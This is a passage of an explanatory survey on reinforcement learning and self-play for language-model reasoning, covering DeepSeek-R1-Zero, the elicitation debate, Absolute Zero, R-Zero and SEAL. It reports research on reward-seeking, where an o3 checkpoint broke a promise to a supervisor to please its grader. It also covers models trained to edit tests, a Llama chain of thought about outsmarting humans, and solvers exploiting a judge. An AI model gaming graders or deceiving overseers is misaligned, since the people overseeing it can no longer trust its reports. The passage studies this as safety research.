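DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors.

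The answers grew steadily longer during training, although neither reward depended on length. Guo and colleagues contributed to this growth at step 8,200 by raising the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. They attribute the growth only to "intrinsic adaptation".

The model also began to check its work, go back and try other approaches. In a well-known example, it was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x and had squared both sides twice when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returned to the original equation and started again by squaring both sides. The published example ends soon afterwards, so we can't tell from it whether the restart helped. The word "wait" also suddenly became more common at one point in training.

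R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek built the version it released as a product, DeepSeek-R1, by first fine-tuning the base model on thousands of examples of more natural reasoning that people had helped rewrite and check. At that stage the model scored only 59.0% on AIME, but further training raised this to 79.8%. The final R1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% compared with 75.8%).

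*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer preprint of the study, warns that the vivid first-person style of R1's reasoning mostly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers and is not a sign of human-like intelligence or autonomous problem solving. The warning applies to R1 and not to R1-Zero, because nobody had rewritten R1-Zero's reasoning.

### What people supplied

DeepSeek's staff set the goal, wrote the template and the reward rules, and chose the problems. According to the preprint, the reasoning problems for reinforcement learning included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. All came with answers or tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

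People also supplied much of what the base model knew. Its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek writes exposed the model to many examples of reasoning. Some web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

R1-Zero supplied only one of the loop's five parts, the attempts. The small Gemma models that graded their own logic puzzles also supplied the checks, but they improved far less. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were so different, but it shows that a large gain is poor evidence of a model's independence. Guo and colleagues credit hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power with unlocking the potential of pretrained models.

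"Unlocking" suggests that the ability was already there, and researchers have argued about this ever since.

### Evidence that the ability was already there

Yue and colleagues mainly found that base models overtake their trained versions when both get enough attempts. In one training run they tracked, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but stopped solving some it had solved only rarely. Switching algorithms made little difference. With each of the six they tried, including GRPO, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

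Their test can detect new abilities, at least in some cases. After a small model was trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 (distillation), its pass@k was higher than the base model's at every k. By contrast, solutions from a reinforcement-trained model were about as predictable to its base model as the base model's own most typical solutions, although this check covered only two AIME problems.

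Base models also reflect on their work before any reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found long, reflective, correct solutions among a base model's 2,048 attempts at the hardest AIME problems. *NeuReasoner* (2026) summarises other work in which base models had "aha moments" without reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues, on the starting habits that let such training work, as evidence that base models already backtrack and verify. GRPO can reward a habit such as checking only if it appears in some of the model's attempts.

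In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) brought out much of the reasoning ability with two tokens. They made the open base model Olmo-3-7B start every answer with a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". Its accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting with "Alright," raised the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%.

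The researchers found these openings without an answer key, by looking for likely openings after which repeated attempts tended to reach the same answer. Reinforcement learning made the same openings more likely, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions about how a given text would continue.

Olmo probably learned to link "Okay" with reasoning from its training text. Late in its pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with that word. To test whether such patterns can turn a word into a cue, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model from an earlier saved copy. They used a tenth of the usual data, so scores were lower overall. Opening with "Chicken" now gave 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4% without the edit. On one factorization problem,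 the model trained on unedited data had responded to "Chicken" by making up a problem about chicken nuggets. "Okay" still worked after the edit, at 38.3%, possibly because it had already raised accuracy before this stage of training. Its effect disappeared only when the researchers also used the word to introduce questions in the data. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

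Reinforcement learning may therefore succeed partly because developers put reasoning examples into the base model's training data. This is less clear for DeepSeek than for Olmo, because DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic OpenAI text in the last phase of pretraining.

Some model families improve even when the rewards are random or wrong (Shao, Li et al., *Spurious Rewards*, 2025). If a coin toss decides each reward, the expected advantage of every attempt is zero, and the rewards contain no information about which methods work. Any lasting gain presumably comes from side effects of the training procedure, such as clipping, that strengthen habits the model already has. Because only some families show this effect, it is risky to generalize from experiments on a single one.

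### Evidence that training adds something

Part of the case for elicitation depends on pass@k, which counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. As they had with school arithmetic, Yue and colleagues read the working for AIME problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. Base models also caught up on programming tasks, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible. Guessing inflates the base models' scores, but it does not seem to explain the whole pattern.

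Other researchers think that the training runs in such comparisons were too short. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model never solved. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* reports results on maths problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning on other hard problems raised the model's accuracy on these to 10.8%, where it levelled off, and further training with comments from a verifier raised it to 14.7%. But 32 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 32 about 72% of the time.

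*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds some support for both sides in a small Qwen model. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, but continuing for 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers also examined 29 school maths problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

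*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making a model more reliable at small steps it can already do. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises that figure to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but a few hundred samples from it would probably not include a complete solution.

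*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. This is some evidence that training built new reasoning behaviour. The paper treats it as direct evidence, which seems too strong, since a feature might also become active because the model now often writes a kind of text that it used to write very rarely.

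### A few decisions that redirect the answer

Zhang and colleagues looked for the token choices that make a trained model better. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version of it on 120 AIME problems. In their main experiment, the base model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the trained model's token replaced the base model's. The tokens differed only about 4% of the time.

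| Who or what chose the tokens | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at certain points | 4.5 | 20.8 |

Those few replacements recovered 90.5% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Replacing only the opening word recovered 35%, so most of the benefit came from later choices. The opening word's share was much larger in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but the two teams used different models, different length limits and mostly different problems.

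Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule did harm, even though the trained model used the word about 5.7 times per answer and the base model only 0.3 times. In one successful answer, the base model had just added 404 and 405 when the trained model chose "Wait", and a check for double counting followed. The word helped there because there was something to check. In a sample of successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were words that mark an opening or a pause.

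This makes pure elicitation harder to defend, at least if it means turning on a single ability the base model already had. The trained model had learned which continuation to choose at many points in an argument, although the base model could carry on from each choice. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one. The combined system's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also note that their results do not show that training creates solutions the base model could never have written.

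The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a growing consensus that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only elicits existing ones depends on the task. Where the base model already succeeds, reinforcement learning mainly makes it succeed more often, but new behaviour may appear on problems near the limit of its ability. This fits most of the evidence. Elicitation explains the results of short training runs on familiar kinds of problem well, and nobody has shown that R1-Zero's gains were of a different kind. New results in mathematics show that AI can now find things that were in no training text, but not how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning.

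### Whose goal the trained model pursues

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model aims at. Developers reward what they can check and hope the model learns to do what they want. A model that tries to do the task well behaves the same as one that tries to get a high score from the grader, as long as the grader rewards good work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant only to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

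To change what each checkpoint believed about its grader, the researchers fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They used fine-tuning because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. The conflict between grader and leadership was necessary because, in early trials without one, models told about one party's preference often assumed that others shared it.

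In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish a programming task only by breaking the promise. The percentages of broken promises were:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader wants the task finished | Believes the grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

In each case, the model believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward. In one attempt, it made the promise and broke it after writing in its chain of thought that leadership treated broken commitments as failures, but that the grader would run tests and fail an unfinished task.

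For most of their tests, the researchers used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They measured the effect as a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants it) − logit(rate when the grader does not),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale makes changes comparable when some behaviours are common and others rare. On the promise test, the gap would be about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour also grew during training. When the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, the gaps changed much less. Later checkpoints were therefore not just following all the invented documents more closely.

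This tendency, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking, was also stronger in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks so that they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. In one, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted a choice of programming style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. In the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, up from 2.

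The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. On some tests the growth was small or uncertain. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The results do not show how strong the tendency is in released models, which have had safety training, and the study did not include R1-Zero. DeepSeek's fixed rules gave the model less opportunity to please a grader than a neural scorer would have, but they still rewarded any output that passed the check.

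On the promise test, the late checkpoint seems to have aimed for the grader's approval, because training had repeatedly rewarded whatever the grader approved of. This was neither the goal its developers intended nor one the model had worked out for itself. A model's goal can therefore drift away from its developers' without the model having real autonomy in ends. Højmark and colleagues add that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. Their method cannot distinguish these cases, because both kinds of model would try to please the grader for as long as it was there.

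## Absolute Zero and R-Zero: models that set their own problems

DeepSeek's staff collected tens of thousands of problems with known answers to train R1-Zero. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed no such collection. It became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, because every game posed new problems and the rules determined who had won. In this method, called self-play, one model or two copies of it both set the tasks and attempt them. A language model that makes up its own maths problems has no game rules to determine which answers are right, so it needs another way to check them.

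### Absolute Zero: programs as problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) uses the same model as both the proposer, which sets tasks, and the solver, which attempts them. The model writes short Python programs, and running a program gives the right answer to questions about it.

Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program returns. For a program that divides pupils by seats and rounds up, the three kinds of task would be:

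| Task | What the solver sees | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | The program and the input (50, 12) | 5 |
| Find an input | The program and the output 5 | (50, 12), or any other input that gives 5 |
| Infer the program | A short description and examples such as (50, 12) → 5 and (48, 12) → 4 | A program that also gets some hidden examples right |

One round of training works like this:

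1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that should differ from them. To set an inference task, it takes one of its earlier programs and writes several new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. A script rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses packages that could damage the system, or gives different outputs when run twice. Otherwise the output becomes the stored answer.
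3. The model attempts the task several times, and Python checks each attempt.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on its rewards in both roles.

The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward for a valid task depends on the share s̄ of attempts that succeed:

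reward = 0 if s̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − s̄ otherwise.

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, the proposer gets a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it succeeds in 6, the proposer gets 0.25. If it succeeds in none or all of them, the proposer gets nothing, because the solver has little to learn from a task that is impossible or trivial.

A single success in eight would earn even more, 0.875, so the formula might seem to push the proposer towards nearly impossible tasks. But the solver often fails such tasks every time, and then they earn nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the average reward over n attempts is

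(1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ,

which for eight attempts is highest when s is about 0.26. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four.

### Results against human-curated problems

Zhao and colleagues started from two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, a general one and one that Alibaba had trained further on code. They compared them with models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on problems collected by people. The average scores on coding and maths benchmarks, in per cent, included these:

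| Starting model | Problems used for training | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code | Its own | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Code | 22,000 coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| General | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General | Its own | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General | 57,000 maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The code model scored 50.4%, 1.8 points above the previous best of 48.6% (last row), but the two models had different starting points. When both methods started from the same general model, training on the 57,000 curated problems gave a slightly better result than self-play. The jump in maths is still striking because the model was trained only on programs. The comparison models trained on coding problems improved in maths by only 0.65 points on average.

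Larger code models gained more, with the overall score rising by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, somewhat less than it gained from curated maths problems. All these scores come from one greedy answer per question, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from drawing out abilities the models already had.

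In Absolute Zero, the model wrote the tasks and attempted them, Python checked the work, and people chose the three kinds of task and wrote the reward rules. Learning to set good tasks mattered little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general model only to solve tasks and still prompted it to write them, its overall score fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. The score fell to 43.8% when the proposer could no longer see earlier tasks, and to 43.3% when the only tasks were predicting outputs. Variety in the tasks seems to have mattered more than the proposer's skill.

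The Llama model also produced some worrying chains of thought. In the published example, it wrote of an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. A single sentence is hard to interpret. Training rewarded the model for setting tasks that it would usually fail, so it may only have been describing its job as proposer. Zhao and colleagues do not report that the model acted on the idea. Still, such sentences could easily go unnoticed in a loop where nobody reads the tasks.

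### R-Zero: a vote in place of Python

Python can check answers about programs, but it can't mark an arbitrary maths question that a model has just made up. Huang, Yu and colleagues (August 2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore dropped the executor and took the answers from a majority vote. They made two copies of a base model, a challenger and a solver, and trained them in turn with GRPO:

1. The challenger writes maths questions. Its prompt, which the researchers wrote, asks for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.
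2. The solver answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and p is the share of answers that agree with it.
3. The challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
4. After a few updates, the challenger writes 8,000 new questions. A script keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.
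5. The solver trains on these questions, with the pseudo-labels as the answer key.

| Answers that agree, out of 10 | Challenger's reward before any penalty | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | No |
| 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.2 | No |
| 10 | 0 | No |

R-Zero justifies the reward with a result about how much a solver can learn from a question. If the solver succeeds with probability p, its distance from the best possible solver is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a setting of the training algorithm. This bound is highest at p = ½. But R-Zero measures only how often the solver gives its most common answer, which equals the success rate only when that answer is right.

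The method worked well at first. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven maths benchmarks had risen from 42.6% to about 49.1%. Its score on three sets of general reasoning questions also rose, from 26.3% to 31.2%, although it had trained only on maths. With an untrained challenger, the maths average reached 45.0%, so learning to set questions mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. The same model reached 46.4% with Absolute Zero's method, so removing the executor seemed to do no harm.

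### Why the gains reversed

A fourth round lowered the model's maths average from 49.1% to 46.5%. The performance of a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, started to decline after its first round.

The pseudo-labels became less accurate over successive rounds. Huang and colleagues compared them with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 79% matched in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Google's Gemini gave lower figures, falling from 71% to 42% over four rounds. The researchers attributed the decline to harder questions, on which a vote is less reliable. The first-round solver did score lower on later questions, dropping from 59% to 47%.

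Bad labels only partly explained the decline. The smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspected that the models were also losing variety, as in the experiments on model collapse. When a single model played both roles, its score peaked after one round, and by the third round only 32.6% of its labels were right. Absolute Zero also used a single model, but its labels came from Python.

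In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) reran R-Zero and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge the validity of 200 questions from each round. Many had no proper answer because they lacked a condition, contradicted themselves or used an ambiguous term. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that the filter kept for training, only 27.64% were valid.

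The filter made this worse because invalid questions tend to split the solver's answers. Suppose the challenger asks how many minibuses 50 pupils need but leaves out how many seats each one has. If the solver assumes 12 seats in six attempts out of ten and 16 in the others, it answers 5 six times and 4 four times. The challenger then gets a reward of 0.8, and the question goes into the training set with 5 as its "correct" answer. If the challenger had specified 12 seats, a competent solver might have answered 5 nine times out of ten. The reward would then have been 0.2, and the script would have discarded the question as too easy.

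The two percentages for the fifth round imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to improve quality, since very low agreement often means a question is unclear. It did help over the first few rounds, and removing it lowered the maths average by 1.7 points. But it removes all the clear questions that the solver can already answer and only the most confusing of the unclear ones. As the solver improves, clear questions that still split its answers probably become harder to write, while questions with missing information remain easy to write.

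An invalid question has no right answer for GPT-4o to give, so some of the apparent rise in difficulty in the earlier figures may have come from an increase in invalid questions.

To test whether the invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both included the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the first set, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, changing their difficulty as little as possible. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.9% on the maths benchmarks after training on the repaired set and 46.5% after training on the original set, barely above the 46.2% it scored before training.

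Repetition was another problem. In a sample from the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5% of the total. R-Zero's penalty was supposed to prevent this, but it grouped questions by shared wording, so differences in phrasing or notation split the most common type into 22 groups. Each question's penalty equals its group's share of the batch. If a type filled 30% of a batch, each of its questions should get a penalty of 0.3, but would get less than 0.014 if the type were split evenly into 22 groups.

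### Repairing the loop

Li and colleagues' fix, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject bad questions. Before self-play begins, the base model trains on old R-Zero questions labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol and learns to reply with either an answer or "INVALID". During self-play, the solver replies to each new question nine times. If more than half of its replies are "INVALID", the challenger gets a negative reward.

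To limit repetition, a frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the batch and rejects it if any of them poses the same kind of task. If a share q of the batch is of that kind, the question passes with probability about (1 − q)⁸, which is 43% when q is 10% and 6% when q is 30%. Doubling the number of comparisons reduced repetition further but lowered scores, possibly because it blocked harder versions of familiar problems.

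Over ten rounds, R-Zero's maths average fell to 34.6%, well below that of the untrained model. R-Quest avoided this collapse, reaching 51.6% within five rounds, but then barely improved, scoring 51.9% in the tenth. Removing R-Quest's validity check brought the late collapse back, while removing its check for repetition caused only a mild decline. By the tenth round, the most common answer to a valid question was right 54.7% of the time with R-Quest and 2.1% of the time with R-Zero.

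Two other repairs, OCNR and R-Diverse, mainly reward variety. Their best scores in the first five rounds were 49.6% and 49.8%, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero. These small gains fit the finding that invalid questions caused more of the damage.

R-Quest still depends on a stronger model, although it makes no calls to one once self-play starts. GPT-5.6-Sol made the original validity judgments, and a small, fixed share of those examples stays in the training data every round. The initial training alone raised the maths average by less than a point, so most of the gain came from the solver's later practice.

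Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, also use a separate model. In their system, DiagEvo, a "diagnostician" compares solutions that disagree with the pseudo-label against one that agrees, and records why they went wrong. The challenger then writes questions that target the most common causes. A new filter also drops any question on which the top two answers have similar numbers of votes, since a few more samples could change the label. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 53.0% to 68.3% with DiagEvo, and to 60.6% with R-Zero. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter diagnostician with a 235-billion-parameter one added only one more point. The diagnostician still treats the pseudo-label as correct, so it can mistake a correct solution for an error.

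### Bringing back an outside check

Other systems from 2026 again use an outside check on answers, like the one Python provides in Absolute Zero. The need for this is especially clear with questions about images, where people can easily check the labels. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had human raters examine 500 questions and found that 24% of majority-vote labels were wrong.

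In their method, the model turns an image into a structured record, such as a list of objects and their positions. Fixed programs write a question from the record and calculate its answer. The model then checks each fact behind the answer, and the system drops the question if any check fails. Raters judged 94% of these answers correct. A 2-billion-parameter model's average score on ten benchmarks rose by 3.2 points, and by 3.8 after three rounds. The best earlier method of this kind added 1.0 point. People wrote the question templates, so the model has less freedom in choosing its tasks.

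Documents can serve a similar purpose when a task has no single right answer. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the challenger reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task such as a long question, a summary or a plan. A frozen copy of the starting model uses the article to write a list of criteria. The solver sees only the task and must search for the information it needs. The frozen copy then judges which criteria the response meets. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver meets about half of them.

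Kwan and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 curated prompts, using the same model as judge. The average scores were:

| Model and benchmarks | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended tasks | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, open-ended tasks | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, open-ended tasks | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, short factual questions | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
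| Qwen3-8B, short factual questions | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, short factual questions | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

The largest gains were 10.4 points on open-ended tasks and 13.8 on short questions, which were not part of the training. Kwan and colleagues call the method data-free, meaning that it needs no curated tasks, but it still uses Wikipedia articles written by people. The runs lasted three rounds, and R-Zero's larger model was also still improving at that point.

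Both roles learned to exploit the judge. When the researchers left out checks on the tasks, the challenger wrote generic tasks unrelated to the article. Without a length penalty, the solver's answers kept getting longer because the judge tends to score long answers higher. People had to notice these failures and write rules against them.

A fixed judge may also limit how far the solver can improve, because it eventually can no longer distinguish between good answers. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as well, using pairs of answers in which one is assumed to be better. The solver's answer is assumed to be better than the challenger's, since only the solver practises answering. An answer assembled by splitting a task into parts is assumed to be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. Scores kept rising for at least ten rounds, while those of the comparison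 methods declined after two. The title includes "zero data", but the judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model for scoring answers, so it had already learned elsewhere what a good answer looks like.

For agents, the environment can provide the check. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), search agents trained on questions they generate themselves match or exceed strong agents trained with supervision. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) surveys other variants that use formal verification to check generated programs, or a specification to define correct tool use. In the paper's own system, the proposer explores an environment, completes a task and saves the resulting state. The solver succeeds if it reaches a matching state, so every task is achievable and can be checked reliably.

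The proposer also saves states along the way, and the solver gets partial credit for reaching them. Partial credit helps because GRPO gets no training signal from the outcome when every attempt in a group fails. A solver that completes a task 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about 66% of the time. On AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated phone and computer apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent completed 59.67% of tasks after this training, compared with 62.65% after reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, AppWorld's developers spent five months creating those tasks and their checks.

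### Starting from untrained models

All these systems begin with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (September 2026) removed that training too, starting with two small transformers whose weights were random. The generator writes programs, and the learner practises predicting their output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, images and sound as sequences of bytes.

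The programs run on a simple universal machine, which can in principle carry out any computation. Its language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, and any string of them runs without an error. The generator therefore doesn't have to learn the language's grammar before it can produce usable data. One of its programs outputs 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on.

It is difficult to say which programs are worth learning from. The researchers first considered rewarding output that the learner finds hard to predict, but random bytes are the hardest of all to predict and teach nothing. They settled on a measure of learning progress, which compares the change that a new sequence would make to the learner's weights with the direction in which those weights have recently been moving. In round e, the reward for a program with output y is

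r = | ∇L(y; θₑ) · Pₑ(θₑ⸝₂ − θₑ) |.

Here L is the learner's prediction error, ∇L is its gradient (the direction of weight change that would raise the error fastest), θₑ is the current weights, and θₑ⸝₂ is the weights from halfway through training so far. Pₑ rescales each weight the same way the training algorithm does.

A learner with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose that since the halfway point they have changed by (2, 0), and ignore the rescaling:

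| Output of the program | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern the learner has mastered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Random bytes | (0, 3) | 0 |
| A new pattern related to earlier ones | (−1, 0.5) | 2 |

The random bytes have the largest gradient, but it points in a direction where the learner has made no lasting progress. Real gradients would rarely align this neatly.

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on text, images, music and other data on which it had never trained. Its error fell predictably as they used more computing power C, following the power law

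L(C) = E + A·C^(−α),

where E is a floor that more computing cannot get below. The fitted α was 0.123 for web text and 0.249 for music. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore removed about 25% of the error above the floor for text and 44% for music. For small photographs it removed 14% or 28%, depending on how the researchers arranged the bytes.

For text, published exponents from training directly on real data run from 0.048 to 0.099, so the self-play exponent is at least as high. The learner can still be worse at predicting text, because the exponent describes how fast the error approaches its floor, and the floor is higher for a model that has never seen any text. A model can't learn the capital of France by running programs, for instance. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts "contingent information" and argue that self-play can teach only structure that many kinds of data share,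 such as copying, repetition and nesting.

The learner improved much more slowly when the researchers drew programs at random from the same language instead of using the generator's. The generator produced a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random draws would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. Data from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play for text and computer code but worse for images, music and speech.

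The learner also picked up new tasks from examples in its input without further training. After enough examples, it could reverse strings and look up stored items with nearly 100% accuracy, which models trained on random programs could not do.

The practical benefit is modest so far. Starting from the self-play model instead of random weights cut the real data needed to train on sound recordings from 496 million to 320 million tokens, not counting the self-play itself. By the end of training, most of the difference in accuracy had disappeared. The largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than those in Absolute Zero, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue in larger models.

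People still made important choices. They designed the machine and its shortcuts, and chose the reward after trying several alternatives on a small scale. They also tuned the learning rates, the batch size and the limit on how far the generator could drift, using the learner's error on web text and human DNA. The learner never trained on that data, but the data influenced the settings used to train it, which the researchers acknowledge as a limited leak. The leak affects the text result most directly, since they did not use images or music for the tuning.

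## SEAL: a model that writes its own fine-tuning data

In self-play, a model chooses its practice problems, but people decide how it learns from them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT, June 2025) describes SEAL, a method that lets a model make part of that decision too. The model reads something new and writes a "self-edit" that determines how its weights will change. The self-edit can be a set of statements to train on or a choice of training settings.

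Fine-tuning a model directly on a short document teaches it little. The document usually states each fact in only one way, and a model that has learned "A is B" often fails a question that starts from B. This weakness is called the reversal curse. Zweiger and colleagues compare SEAL to a student who rewrites a textbook as notes before an exam.

### One passage through both loops

Take an invented passage: "The Arlen lighthouse opened in 1871. Its keeper, Ida Voss, replaced the oil lamp with an electric one in 1924. The navy closed the station in 1960." The inner loop updates the model on it:

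1. The model lists implications of the passage. It might write that the lighthouse burned oil for 53 years, or that Voss was its keeper in 1924.
2. A script fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list. It uses LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, such as who was in charge when the lighthouse got electric light. GPT-4.1 compares its replies with reference answers.

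The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits:

1. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the inner loop tests each one three times.
2. A script keeps the self-edit with the highest average score for each passage.
3. Fine-tuning on these 50 self-edits makes the model more likely to write similar ones, and the next round begins.

If θ stands for the model's weights, the basic rule is

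θ′ = fine-tune(θ, self-edit), and reward = 1 if θ′ answers better than θ, otherwise 0.

For each passage, only the best of the five self-edits counts as a success. The outer loop applies Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM procedure to training data instead of solutions. The reward depends on the current weights, so a self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one, and the model has to write new self-edits each round. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO but found the training unstable.

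### Questions about a passage no longer in view

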